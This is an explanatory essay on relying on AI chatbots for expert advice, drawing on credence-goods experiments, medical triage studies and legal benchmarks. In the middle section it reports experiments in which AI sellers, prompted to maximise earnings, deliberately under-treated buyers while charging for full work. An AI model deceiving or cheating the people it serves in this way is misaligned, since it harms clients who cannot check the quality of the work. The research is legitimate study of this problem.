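Liability worked about as well as the theory predicted, but verifiability had almost no effect, which seems to be because of the prices sellers chose. Only about 4% of their price pairs gave the same profit on both treatments. With verifiability alone, the most common pair was 6 for the small treatment and 8 for the large one, which splits the gains evenly if the seller is honest. But the seller makes 4 points on the small treatment and only 2 on the large one, and so earns more by doing too little. Without liability, buyers earned an average of about 1 point a round and would have done better by never trading.

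Competition and reputation did less to keep tradespeople honest than people often expect. When buyers could choose among sellers and recognise them, but had neither liability nor verifiability to protect them, 85% traded. Sellers gave the small treatment for 64% of large problems, and the market achieved only 14% of the possible gains. Competition lowered prices by about two points without improving the work. Adding verifiability raised the gains to 46%, still far below what liability achieved by itself.

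Liability was perfect in the experiment because the rules made it impossible for sellers to supply too little. No court or guarantee scheme is nearly that effective, so the experiment probably overstates how much liability helps in practice. The players were also students, and Chiu and Karni cite another experiment in which car mechanics were more prone than students to supply unnecessary work. Still, hiring a stranger is reasonable partly because many strangers are honest. Even with neither rule in place, 27% of sellers treated every buyer properly in all 16 rounds, although they earned less by doing so.

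Many chatbots can show their sources and a summary of their reasoning, which is a little like a tradesperson showing a customer the parts they replaced. The layperson sees what went into the answer but still can't tell whether it was right. In the experiment, this kind of openness did very little to protect buyers.

### AI systems as sellers and buyers

Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, tested AI sellers in a one-round version of the same game, with human buyers in the United States. He told Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, to care only about maximising the seller's earnings. With neither rule, 66% of buyers traded when the sellers were human, compared with 44% to 50% when they were AI. With liability, 77% or 78% traded with either kind of seller. Buyers apparently stopped minding whether the seller was human or AI once they could rely on the outcome.

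The buyers were right to be wary. When neither rule applied, the AI always chose the small treatment and charged for the large one, while only 15% to 20% of human sellers overcharged.

Erlei then let human sellers hand their decisions to the AI and choose its goal. With neither rule, 80% of buyers traded if they could see which goal the seller had picked, and 66% if they couldn't. Sellers who had told the AI to maximise the combined earnings of both sides attracted 58% of buyers when the goal was visible, against 20% when it was hidden. This is promising for AI, since nobody can inspect a builder's motives this way. But the experimenter assured these buyers that the stated goal was the real one, whereas a chatbot user has to rely on the assurance of the developer, or of a business that has set up the chatbot for its own customers.

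In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, play both the buyers and the sellers. When the sellers competed for buyers, had no assigned goal and were bound by neither rule, they chose the small treatment for 99.8% of large problems, compared with 73% for the students in 2011. When the prompt added "You only care about fairness between yourself and Player B", the AI sellers' rate fell to 1.7%.

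The experiment shows how much a model's behavior can depend on a single sentence of instructions. People vary in honesty, but a seller could hardly make an honest builder dishonest by changing a line of text that the customer never sees. The experiment doesn't show that a chatbot will cheat a homeowner who asks about a wall. The prompt told the model to play a participant in an experiment and find a strategy, and it called the two sides Player A and Player B, which is closer to playing poker than to advising a client. Newer models may also behave differently.

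The AI buyers did badly too. They mostly looked for low prices and gave little thought to the incentives those prices created for sellers. In one version they could recognise sellers who had cheated them, but kept buying from them. Over 16 rounds, the four buyers earned a total of $55 in game money, when they could have had $102 by staying out of the market. The students learned faster. Without liability, they traded in 57% of rounds after a seller had treated them properly, and in 32% after one had done too little. A homeowner who sends an agent to find a builder should therefore be careful about letting it pick the cheapest quote.

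All of these sellers cheated on purpose, whereas the usual worry about an AI adviser is an honest mistake. *Doing Less for More* (2025) distinguishes cheating from honest mistakes in a model of experts who sometimes misdiagnose, and notes that limited ability can partly excuse an expert from liability. Either way, the homeowner is left with a beam that is too light. If the mistake was honest, knowing the adviser's motives would not have helped. The kind of liability used in the laboratory covers both cases, because the seller must solve the problem whatever caused the error.

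### What protects the client of a tradesperson

Outside the laboratory, clients depend on a mixture of protections, and an AI service has some of them.

| Protection | What it does for the client | Does an AI service have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Shows training, and lets a regulator stop bad practitioners | No. Test scores partly replace the evidence of ability |
| Site visit | Turns up facts the client didn't know to mention | No. Photographs and uploaded documents are a partial substitute |
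| References | Show how earlier jobs turned out | A substitute: published tests, which can cover thousands of cases |
| Written quote | Fixes the work and the price in advance | Partly. The advice is in writing and the price is known, but it promises no result |
| Guarantee | Makes the firm come back and fix its mistakes | No. A chatbot can correct its answer but not the damage |
| Insurance | Pays for damage the firm couldn't afford | Generally not, for an ordinary user |
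| Inspection | Gives a second person the chance to catch a fault | Only if somebody else inspects the finished work |
| Stake in the outcome | Bad work costs the tradesperson income and reputation | The AI has none. Its developer has some |

Licences and references are mainly evidence that a tradesperson is competent. Good test results can provide the same evidence for an AI, and are often more reliable than references from customers the tradesperson chose.

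A site visit is harder for AI to replace than a review of documents. A builder on site can knock on a wall, check whether another wall stands on top of it upstairs, and lift a floorboard to see which way the joists run. A homeowner could do all this and report the results to a chatbot, but would first have to know that these checks mattered. If a tenant uploads the tenancy agreement and the landlord's emails, however, a chatbot can read much of what a solicitor would read.

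AI services offer no substitute for a tradesperson's guarantee and insurance, which together are the closest thing in ordinary life to the rule that made such a difference in the experiment. So even if the AI is as competent as the electrician, relying on it differs from hiring the electrician in the way that the evidence suggests matters most. This could be fixed without a more capable model, for example if a developer or an insurer agreed to pay for losses from bad advice.

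An AI developer has very little at stake in any one answer, although it has a reputation to protect and could lose far more than any builder in a scandal over dangerous advice. A builder with 30 customers a year would suffer if several of them complained to their neighbours, while OpenAI would hardly notice losing one user.

Many tradespeople also lack these protections. In Britain, gas engineers have to register, but anybody can call themselves a builder. A ten-year guarantee is worth nothing if the firm closes in the third year. Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention an old estimate from the US Department of Transportation that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary. Chiu and Karni describe a 2012 field experiment by Henry Schneider that found garages doing both too much work and too little. This evidence is about car repairs, so it doesn't show how often builders cheat, but building work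 has the same features that cause these problems in garages.

AI should therefore be compared with the help a person could actually get. Choosing a chatbot over an insured electrician who guarantees the work means giving up the insurance, the guarantee and an in-person visit. If the alternative is an uninsured handyman, the person gives up much less, though they still lose the visit.

### Who pays for the advice

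Unlike a builder, a chatbot normally doesn't sell the work or materials it recommends. Some societies deliberately separate advice from sales in this way. Dulleck and Kerschbamer give the example of keeping pharmacies separate from doctors so that doctors don't profit from the drugs they prescribe.

However, the way developers charge for chatbots creates the opposite temptation. Most people use chatbots for free or for a fixed monthly fee, while long searches and calculations cost the developer money. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's theory, a fixed price keeps a seller honest only if the seller must also solve the problem; otherwise, the seller always does the cheap job. They suggest that something similar may explain why patients of health maintenance organisations, American insurers that provide care for a fixed premium, complained of getting cheap treatments when they needed expensive ones.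 If the theory carries over, the greater danger with a chatbot is that it will put too little work into the answer, rather than recommend too much work. Developers also compete on published test results, which gives them a reason to make chatbots more thorough, but the tenant can't tell whether a particular answer got a thorough search or a quick one.

Advertising gives AI companies some of the incentive that builders have to encourage spending. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States for adults on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan, Go. By October it had extended them to 89 countries and more than 100,000 businesses had advertised, according to Reuters' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*. About 26% of ChatGPT's responses carried an advertisement in August, according to Similarweb data in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Ads Business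 Alone Hits $1B Annualized Revenue*. The advertisements appear when a question suggests that the user wants to buy something, as a question about replacing a wall with a beam might.

OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and that they are labelled and kept visually separate from them. OpenAI chooses the ads partly by the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats. Users of the free plan can opt out of ads, but then get fewer free messages a day.

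If OpenAI keeps its promise not to let advertisers change its answers, a homeowner who asks for advice is in much the same position as someone reading a newspaper's advice column printed next to builders' advertisements. That is much better than taking advice from the builder. Advertising brings in only about 2.5% of OpenAI's revenue, so letting advertisers change the answers would risk a large business for a small one. But that share may grow, and users who see only their own answers can't check whether the company is keeping its promise. Anthropic, by contrast, has kept advertisements out of Claude.

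MarTech's *OpenAI ad experiment could change what happens after the click* describes a newer kind of advertisement that, when clicked, opens a conversation with an AI agent for the advertiser's business. The business can give the agent its own instructions, and the agent answers questions, shows products and collects potential customers' details. Reuters reports that OpenAI began testing these agents with selected American advertisers in September 2026.

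A homeowner who clicks on a builder's advertisement and asks whether the wall needs a beam would then be asking the seller, as Darby and Karni described, but in a window that looks much like the one where they had been getting independent advice. Erlei and Meub's results suggest that it matters who writes the agent's instructions. Commissions could have a similar effect, because a developer that takes a cut of sales has a reason to favour answers that end in a purchase. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* reports that OpenAI introduced shopping inside ChatGPT in September 2025, with merchants including Etsy and Walmart. A layperson can at least ask who earns money if they follow the advice, which is one of the easier things on Goldman's list to find out.

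### Second opinions and shared mistakes

Chatbots also make second opinions almost free. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, experts have less reason to cheat when customers can get a second diagnosis, but customers have to pay for it. A homeowner can give a chatbot the builder's quote and ask what each item is for. This works best for the parts of a quote that depend on general knowledge, such as whether a price is unusual. An independent opinion on the condition of a wall still requires someone to come and look at it.

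Customers who know more, or seem to, appear to get better treatment. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Doctors' families may also differ in other ways, such as how they feel about surgery. Chiu and Karni describe an experiment in Athens in which taxi drivers took passengers who seemed not to know the city on significantly longer detours.

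A chatbot may not give people the same protection. Erlei cites a field experiment on repairs in which customers got no better results when they could diagnose the fault themselves, although online ratings did help. In a laboratory study he also cites, better-informed customers made the market work better overall, but those at high risk lost money. So a homeowner with a chatbot's diagnosis may be harder to cheat, but that isn't guaranteed.

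An AI model's mistakes can also spread further than a tradesperson's. An electrician who misremembers a rule will repeat the error in a few hundred homes, while other electricians make other errors. OpenAI says that hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, and if the model gets a rule wrong, it may do so for everyone who asks. A single error could therefore put the same undersized beam in thousands of houses, although this doesn't make any one user's answer more likely to be wrong. But a developer can correct the error for everyone at once, whereas nobody can quickly retrain every electrician in the country.

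Much of the £400 or so that a structural engineer charges the homeowner pays for a visit to the house and a named person who has to answer for the calculation. A chatbot with all the engineer's knowledge would provide neither, and a failed beam could cost many times the fee. The tenant has less to lose by relying on a chatbot, because nearly all the evidence is in documents they can upload, the amount at stake is limited to the deposit and the penalty, and they may have no solicitor to use instead.

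## What people leave out of a question in a field they do not know

Unlike a builder on a site visit, a chatbot has only what the homeowner types or uploads. Unless it asks for more, its advice depends on how well the homeowner can describe a problem in a field they don't know.

Getting a usable description from someone is a large part of an expert's work. A lawyer lets the client tell the whole story and then asks for the date on one letter. Doctors call this taking a history. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha et al., 2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis doctors reached from the referral letter and interview matched their final diagnosis in 66 cases. The doctors knew to ask for the information they needed, much of which the patients already had.

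Laypeople find it hard to tell which facts to include in a question because they do not know the rules that make those facts important. A homeowner who has never heard of listed building consent has no reason to mention that the house is listed.

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes underspecified questions, which lack a fact about the case, from ambiguous ones, where it is unclear what the asker wants. Unlike ambiguity, which tends to show in the wording, a missing fact can't be seen in the question itself. The model can fill the gap with a likely value and answer confidently, and the asker won't notice because they don't know what the model lacked. In a long conversation, every later reply then builds on the same guess.

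### Four faults in one question about a wall

Suppose the homeowner writes, "The wall between my kitchen and dining room is only a partition, so it should be fine to take out, right? What tools do I need?" This is a natural way to ask, but the homeowner has left out facts that decide the answer and assumed, perhaps wrongly, that the wall is only a partition. The homeowner also asks for help removing the wall without saying what problem that would solve, and words the question in a way that invites a yes.

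The omissions are the most serious fault here, because almost any of the missing facts could change the answer:

| Missing fact | The easy case | The case that changes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| What rests on the wall | Nothing: a builder can usually remove it without fitting a beam | A floor, another wall or part of the roof: an engineer has to specify a beam, and props must carry the load while the builder fits it |
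| Which way the joists run (the timbers under the floor above) | Parallel to the wall: it probably doesn't carry that floor, though it may carry a wall or the roof | At right angles to the wall and resting on it: it probably does |
| Jurisdiction | England: removing a load-bearing wall needs building regulations approval | Scotland: the owner normally needs a building warrant before work starts |
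| Listed status | Not listed: the owner needs no listed building consent | Listed, in England: even a wall that carries nothing may need consent, and removing it without that consent is a crime |
| Pipes and cables | None: nothing to move | Some: a plumber or electrician has to move them first, and a gas pipe needs a registered gas engineer |
| Asbestos | Built in Britain since 2000: very unlikely | Older: the wall or ceiling may contain it, so a laboratory should test a sample before anyone breaks anything |

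Two owners could therefore type the same question even though the right answer for one house is "yes, and you could do it in a weekend" and for the other is "not without an engineer, the council's consent and an asbestos test".

Some of these facts are easy to supply. The homeowner knows where the house is and roughly how old it is, and can look up in a few minutes whether it is listed. A pipe inside the wall is harder to find, but a homeowner who had the table could fill in much of it in an afternoon.

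The false premise is that the wall is "only a partition". Perhaps the homeowner knocked on it and it sounded hollow, but a hollow timber-framed wall can also carry a floor. Adding more detail doesn't correct the mistake. If the homeowner gave the age of the house, its location and a floor plan, an adviser who accepted that the wall was a partition might still explain competently how to remove it. The adviser has to contradict the homeowner, or at least ask how they know it is a partition, which a flattering chatbot is least likely to do.

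There is some evidence that current models will contradict people when the danger is plain. In July 2026, Hua and colleagues tested three models, chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, with four scripted patients. Three of the patients said they planned to do something risky, such as going to sleep despite symptoms of a possible diabetic emergency, or massaging a swollen calf that might contain a blood clot. The models corrected the plan in eight of the nine conversations with these patients. But these patients stated their plans outright, whereas the homeowner mentions the premise only in passing while asking about tools.

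The homeowner who asks about tools also hasn't asked whether removing the wall is the best way to get what they want. If the kitchen is dark, a wide opening or a glazed door might fix that and leave most of the wall in place. If the family wants to eat in the kitchen, a different layout might be enough. Programmers call this the XY problem, in which somebody wants X, decides that Y is the way to get it, and asks only about Y. Hua and colleagues describe patients doing the same when they ask a "surface question", such as whether they can sleep, drink or wait.

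A question can include every relevant detail and still ask for the wrong thing. If a tenant supplies all the documents and asks for help writing a letter about a cleaning bill, a chatbot could write an excellent letter, and the tenant would still not have claimed the penalty for an unprotected deposit. But many people have already considered the alternatives and want only what they asked for, such as a list of tools to buy. An adviser who questioned every request would soon become tiresome, so it takes some judgement to decide when to ask what the person is trying to achieve.

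The last fault is the phrase "it should be fine, right?", which states nothing false but makes yes the easy reply. A narrow question can limit even an adviser with no wish to please, because the direct answer may be true but useless. For example, a question from a medical study was "Could this be related to stress?", and for many symptoms the answer is that it could. The homeowner could instead ask "What would I need to find out before removing this wall?", which takes no more effort than the original question and requires no knowledge of building.

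### What 1,298 people told a chatbot

The "stress" question comes from the most careful experiment on how much laypeople lose when they consult a chatbot, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine that they had the symptoms in a written scenario. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could plausibly explain the symptoms.

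The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Participants completed up to two scenarios each, giving 600 responses per group. For each scenario, they chose a course of action and named the conditions behind that choice. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

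| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, at some point in its conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant, after the conversation | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

The models alone named a relevant condition in an average of 94.9% of cases. People did worse with a chatbot than without one. The control group, working without a chatbot, named a relevant condition in 47% of cases, according to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, and its odds of doing so were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users.

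When deciding what to do, chatbot users chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, which was not significantly different from the control group. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. The models could offer less help with this decision because, even when given the whole scenario, they chose correctly only 56.3% of the time on average.

One of the two drops in the table, from about 95% to about 69%, occurred because the models did worse with what participants told them than with the full scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations chosen at random, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the information needed to identify the condition. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. One participant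 with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which pointed to gallstones.

These participants had less excuse than the homeowner for leaving things out, because every relevant fact was on the screen in ordinary language. But they still had to guess which facts to pass on, because the scenarios deliberately included irrelevant details about lifestyle and medical history.

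In a study by Bean and colleagues, two participants with the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues reasonably present this as an inconsistent response to very similar messages, but only the second participant said the headache had come on suddenly, which doctors treat as a major warning sign of this kind of bleed. The first participant left out the word "suddenly", which was in the scenario, and a doctor would have asked how the headache began.

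Extra information could also mislead the model. In two of the 30 conversations, it focused on a single term that was not central to the case, "pre-eclampsia" in one and "Saudi Arabia" in the other. In two more, it began with a correct suggestion but added wrong ones after the participant gave more details. Telling people to write down everything they can think of therefore does not fully solve the problem.

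The remaining drop, from about 69% to under 34.5%, happened between the models' suggestions and the participants' answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they picked out the right suggestions barely better than chance. Part of the drop is an artefact of the scoring, since an answer counted as correct if any condition on it matched, and a shorter list has fewer chances to match. But the drop also fits the earlier evidence that laypeople can't tell good answers from bad ones. When the researchers asked participants to explain their choices, one said the AI had "seemed pretty confident".

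By a rough estimate, better questions would have solved only part of the problem. Participants named a relevant condition about half as often as the models mentioned one in conversation. If that ratio had stayed the same and the models had done as well in conversation as they did alone, about 47% of participants would have named a relevant condition, the same share as in the control group, which had no chatbot.

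### Whether the result still holds

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and the three models they tested are now obsolete. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted in CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* said that the models now behind ChatGPT are significantly better at answering health questions. They surely are, but the old models could already name a relevant condition in 95% of cases, so a lack of medical knowledge was not the main problem in 2024. To close the gap, a newer model would have to get more information from the person or explain itself better.

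Ethan Goh, who leads a group at Stanford that evaluates AI, raised a different objection, telling CNA that people asking about an invented case may behave differently from people asking about their own health. This could bias the result in either direction. Somebody with a real headache can answer any question about it and has a strong reason to persist. But nobody has written out the symptoms for them, and they may be too frightened or in too much pain to read a long reply.

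Tests of newer models have mostly replaced the layperson with a script or another AI. In one script used by Hua and colleagues, the patient opened with "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning" and revealed only later that they had diabetes and had skipped their insulin. All three models' first replies gave advice on home care and warning signs but included no questions about long-term illness or regular medication. The demonstration was small, with each script run once per model, but it suggests that a missing fact can still lead a 2026 model to treat a dangerous case as mild.

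*PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on conversations with simulated users who differed in traits such as how readily they disclosed information. In the medical conversations, the models covered between 40% and 62% of a checklist of necessary questions. The best score on programming problems was 97%. MiniMax M3, which came first on the medical checklist, came last overall. A model that is good at solving problems evidently doesn't always interview users thoroughly.

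Simulated users may also make chatbots look better than they are. When Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more than the real participants. The two groups also found different scenarios hard. Exam scores were also a poor guide to how well people did with a chatbot. In several cases a model scored over 80% on exam questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right.

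Only further trials with people can settle whether newer models do better. One such trial, registered by Huazhong University of Science and Technology as *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025. It compared people using DeepSeek, a Chinese model, with people using a search engine, according to the listing on Veeva, a directory of trials. Newsmax's *Study* (2026) reports that the Oxford team also plans similar studies in other countries and languages, and over time.

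### Legal questions that a lawyer has already tidied up

Courts have long seen the same faults in writing. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) reports that around three-quarters of the 20 million civil cases filed each year in American state courts involve at least one litigant without a lawyer. It also cites a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the American federal courts, in which chief judges and court clerks complained that these litigants left out material information and buried important facts in long narratives.

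Bridgette Toy-Cronin and colleagues measured the difference a lawyer makes at this stage. In their experiment at the University of Otago in New Zealand, reported in *Tighten, Cull and Focus* (2022), laypeople and lawyers explained the same dispute in a mock online court. When recruiting lawyers, the University of Otago (2019) said participants would interview a mock client and then file a claim through a portal modelled on a real Canadian one. Retired judges rated some of the claims without knowing who had written them.

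The laypeople wrote worse claims than the lawyers overall. They reported legally relevant details less well, and when they did include one, they sometimes gave it no clear purpose or confused the reader. They also had trouble with corporate responsibility, which a claimant has to understand to work out whether a company or a person is liable. But some laypeople wrote very good claims, and some lawyers wrote poor ones, including claims so complex that they would have cost too much to pursue. Legal training therefore helps people select the relevant facts, but it doesn't guarantee that they will do it well.

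Lou and Shin apply this to the tests that AI developers use to show progress in law. These benchmarks typically present only the relevant facts, in a sensible order, and make the stage of the case clear. Lou and Shin call that preparation "lawyering" and distinguish it from legal reasoning, which is applying the law to a question that is already well formed. A benchmark score therefore indicates how well a model might work for a lawyer, but it is closer to an upper limit for the tenant, whose question nobody has prepared.

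To illustrate the gap between clean exam questions and messy ones, one paper tested three small OpenAI models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini) on altered versions of 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a benchmark based on law school exams. One version had a typing error every two, three or four words. Another had 10 or 30 sentences about beautiful scenery before the question and the same number after it. A third had two such sentences between each sentence of the question and the next. Accuracy generally fell in all three versions, though not always steadily as the number of typos rose. The models' ranking also changed each time, and the best model on clean questions was not always the best on messy ones.

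Lou and Shin call this experiment a primer and draw no firm conclusions from it. It is weaker evidence for their argument than it first appears, because every degraded question still contained all the facts. The experiment tested rambling and bad typing, the faults a better model can most easily overcome by reading carefully, but not omission, false premises or a badly chosen remedy. The models were also small, and few people mistype every second word. But their argument doesn't depend much on it, because however carefully a model reads, it cannot find a date that the tenant never gave.

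They also warn that progress in AI could widen the gap between people with lawyers and people without. Better legal reasoning helps most when the question is good, and they cite a 2025 finding that training models to reason made them on average 24% worse at declining to answer unanswerable questions. Their warning is plausible but unproven for current models. Even if the gap widened, a self-represented tenant could still be better off with AI than with no help.

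### Practice and templates

People may learn to ask better questions, but learning the expert terms for a problem does not add the facts they left out. *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026) describes how 15 people asked chatbots about health. Three, all new to chatbots, asked for their own words in clinical terms and used those terms from then on, which might make their questions sound more expert. Seven were unsure of details such as when their symptoms occurred, and tended to add them late ("I should have mentioned it's worse at night"). Four ended up starting again.

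Six of the study's 15 participants tried a more promising approach and told the chatbot to "ask me all the questions you need to help with my health condition". This works without any medical knowledge, provided the chatbot asks good questions. Because the study was so small, it is better evidence of what people try than of how much it helps.

Practice probably improves how people ask questions in general more than it teaches them which facts matter in a particular field. Anyone can learn to describe the goal as well as the plan, to ask open questions, and to write "I think it's a partition, but I haven't checked". These habits are useful in medicine, law and building alike. Knowing that joists matter when removing a wall doesn't help with questions in other fields, and most people remove a wall at most once. People also learn from practice mainly by finding out when they went wrong, and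 with credence goods, whose quality is hard for buyers to judge even afterwards, they often don't find out.

A template addresses omissions because someone who knows the field has decided in advance what to ask. Court forms already work this way. A speaker on a panel broadcast by RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, described online forms as a translation service for people who would otherwise include what seemed important to them and leave out what mattered to the court. The New Zealand Law Foundation's *Appropriate foundation key to building successful online court system* (2021) describes a report in which Toy-Cronin argues that forms must prompt people for the details a legal account requires.

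People can still leave out relevant information when they fill in a form. In a 2019 study described by Law360, most people managed to complete a common family court form, but questions that asked for an explanation in their own words caused some difficulty. Even the word "address" can confuse people, who may not know whether it means their own, their opponent's or the court's. The linguist Tatiana Grieshofer compared a paper form used in family cases with its redesigned online version and found improvements, but also wording that could still keep a layperson from giving relevant information. A template also helps only those who pick the right one. For example, a tenant who mistakenly thinks a dispute is about cleaning will fill in the wrong form.

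The developer can instead put the template in the chatbot's instructions. Hua and colleagues added a short instruction telling the models to ask the few most important questions before giving any advice. Advice on home care appeared in 9 of 12 first replies without the instruction and in none with it. But only one of the three models given the instruction asked the vomiting patient about long-term illness or medication in its first reply, so the general instruction did not ensure that the models asked the right question.

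A trial by the Lahore University of Management Sciences, *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, is testing this idea on people and aims to reduce both of the losses that Bean and colleagues found. It began in July 2026, with a planned enrolment of 220 adults. The chatbot must ask about the person's history before it suggests anything, so that people leave less out, and every final answer must list the possible conditions, how likely each one is and what to do next, so that people take more away. The comparison group uses an ordinary version of the same model, GPT-4o. When the trial ends in July 2027, it will give a good estimate of what these requirements add, but for a chatbot released three years earlier.

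## Whether AI systems notice and ask for the missing facts

A person who leaves out a vital fact can still get good advice if the adviser asks for it. In *On Wednesdays, We Ask Questions*, Steenhuis and Harvey (2026) describe a case from when one of them was a new lawyer. A client swore that a voodoo doll was harming her, which did not sound like something a court could help with. By asking more questions, the lawyer learned that a housemate was threatening the client with violence, and helped her get a restraining order.

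In this first interview, which lawyers call intake, the adviser has to notice that the facts so far don't settle the matter. A tenant who writes only that the landlord is keeping the whole deposit hasn't said whether a deposit scheme holds it, when they paid it or whether the flat is in England. The adviser then has to work out which missing fact is most likely to change the advice. For this tenant, it is probably whether a scheme holds the deposit, because the penalty for not protecting it can be larger than the deposit itself. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests this step with reasoning problems that a model can solve once it has asked for one missing value.

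The client also has to be able to answer the adviser's questions. "Did your landlord comply with section 213 of the Housing Act?" would baffle most tenants, but an adviser can learn much the same fact by asking "Did you get anything in writing that named a deposit scheme?" When staff at the Oregon State Bar tried out a tool that Steenhuis and Harvey were studying, they objected to abbreviations such as DUII (Oregon's term for drink-driving) and to questions the person had already answered. Finally, the adviser has to correct anything important the client has got wrong.

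Language models may fail to ask for missing facts because of how developers train them. People who rate single replies probably prefer a full answer over a clarifying question because it looks more helpful. Practice problems with checkable solutions nearly always contain all the facts, so a model that learns from them gains nothing by asking for more. This explanation is plausible but hard to confirm from outside the companies. It fits the 2025 finding by Kirichenko and colleagues, which Lou and Shin cite, that training models to reason made them worse at declining to answer unanswerable questions.

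### How much asking improves a legal prediction

*LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) contains the most thorough test of whether asking helps. It began with a pilot study of what people leave out. Eight law students and eight students without legal training read the claims and facts of 50 Chinese civil cases, for two minutes each. The researchers then hid the text, and the students wrote to a legal assistant as if they were the claimant, asking whether the court would support them. The outcome of each case depended on two facts that legal experts had picked out of the judgment.

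The students without legal training included 68.1% of these facts and the law students 86.6%, in messages of similar length. The lay students left out at least one of the two facts in 44% of their messages, and the law students in 21%. The task partly measures memory, and people may remember a fact better if they know why it matters. Real tenants don't have to memorise their own disputes, but they also haven't just read a clear summary, so they could leave out facts more or less often than the students did.

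The researchers gave the incomplete messages to GPT-5.4, GLM-5 and Kimi-K2.5, and had another model sort the replies. Only 4% to 7% of the replies told the user that the information was inadequate. Between 34% and 41% predicted the verdict, and 20% to 32% gave general advice that ignored the gap. In one case, a farmer wrote that his neighbour had taken 500 bundles of his cornstalks, days after the police had settled an earlier quarrel between them and both had signed a document. Kimi-K2.5 told him that he could "absolutely" sue for the loss. It did not ask what the document said, although he might have agreed in it to give up the cornstalks.

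The remaining 27% to 35% of replies explained how the advice would differ depending on the missing fact. This can be as good as asking for the fact, or better if the person doesn't know it. One worker with unpaid wages couldn't say whether his employer was the boss or the foreman, and barely remembered the agreement he had signed. Gemini 3.1 Pro explained both possibilities and recommended suing both men, which the worker could do without knowing which of them was his employer.

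The researchers built the main benchmark from 432 Chinese civil judgments covering 36 kinds of dispute. An AI model turned each judgment into two consultations, one with all the facts and one without the facts that decided the case, and legal experts corrected them. The researchers then tested eight general models and two Chinese legal models, telling each to predict the verdict if the facts were sufficient and otherwise to ask about one missing point at a time. The results therefore show what models do when told to look for missing facts, an instruction ordinary users seldom give.

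Claude Opus 5 recognised the most incomplete consultations, at 84%. When the instructions required a question, it asked at least one relevant and answerable question within two attempts in 74% of cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 73%. Models asked useful questions least often when the dispute was about an amount of money, perhaps because the relevant figures were scattered through the story.

To find out whether the questions improved the advice, the researchers compared the models' predictions with what the courts had decided on 657 claims. A court could dismiss a claim, support part of it or support it fully. Counting correct predictions would treat all mistakes alike, so the researchers used a measure called quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large errors more. If the three verdicts are numbered 0, 1 and 2, the score is

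$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of claims on which the model predicted verdict $i$ and the court reached verdict $j$. $E_{ij}$ is the share expected if the model predicted each verdict as often as it did, but without regard to the case. Predicting partial support for a claim that the court dismissed carries a penalty of 1, and predicting full support carries a penalty of 4. Perfect predictions score 1, and predictions unrelated to the verdicts score about 0.

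Claude Opus 5 scored 0.431 when it answered the incomplete consultations at once, meaning its errors were penalized 57% as much as unrelated guesses would have been. It scored 0.518 after up to three rounds of questions and 0.646 with the complete consultations. Asking therefore recovered 0.087 of the 0.215 it had lost to the missing facts, or about 40%. GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 26% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 30%. Across all ten models, asking raised the average score from 0.350 to 0.390, about a quarter of the way to the 0.510 they averaged with full facts. Two models did slightly worse after asking.

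Even with every fact, the best model fell far short of matching the courts' decisions, so asking better questions would solve only part of the problem. But giving Claude the full facts made a bigger difference than switching from one leading model to another. Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost the same on the incomplete consultations.

The researchers also tested whether a model's choice of questions matters. They gave three models the missing facts and had them write questions meant either to draw out those facts or to avoid them. A simulated client answered three questions per conversation, and the same model then predicted the verdict from the conversation alone.

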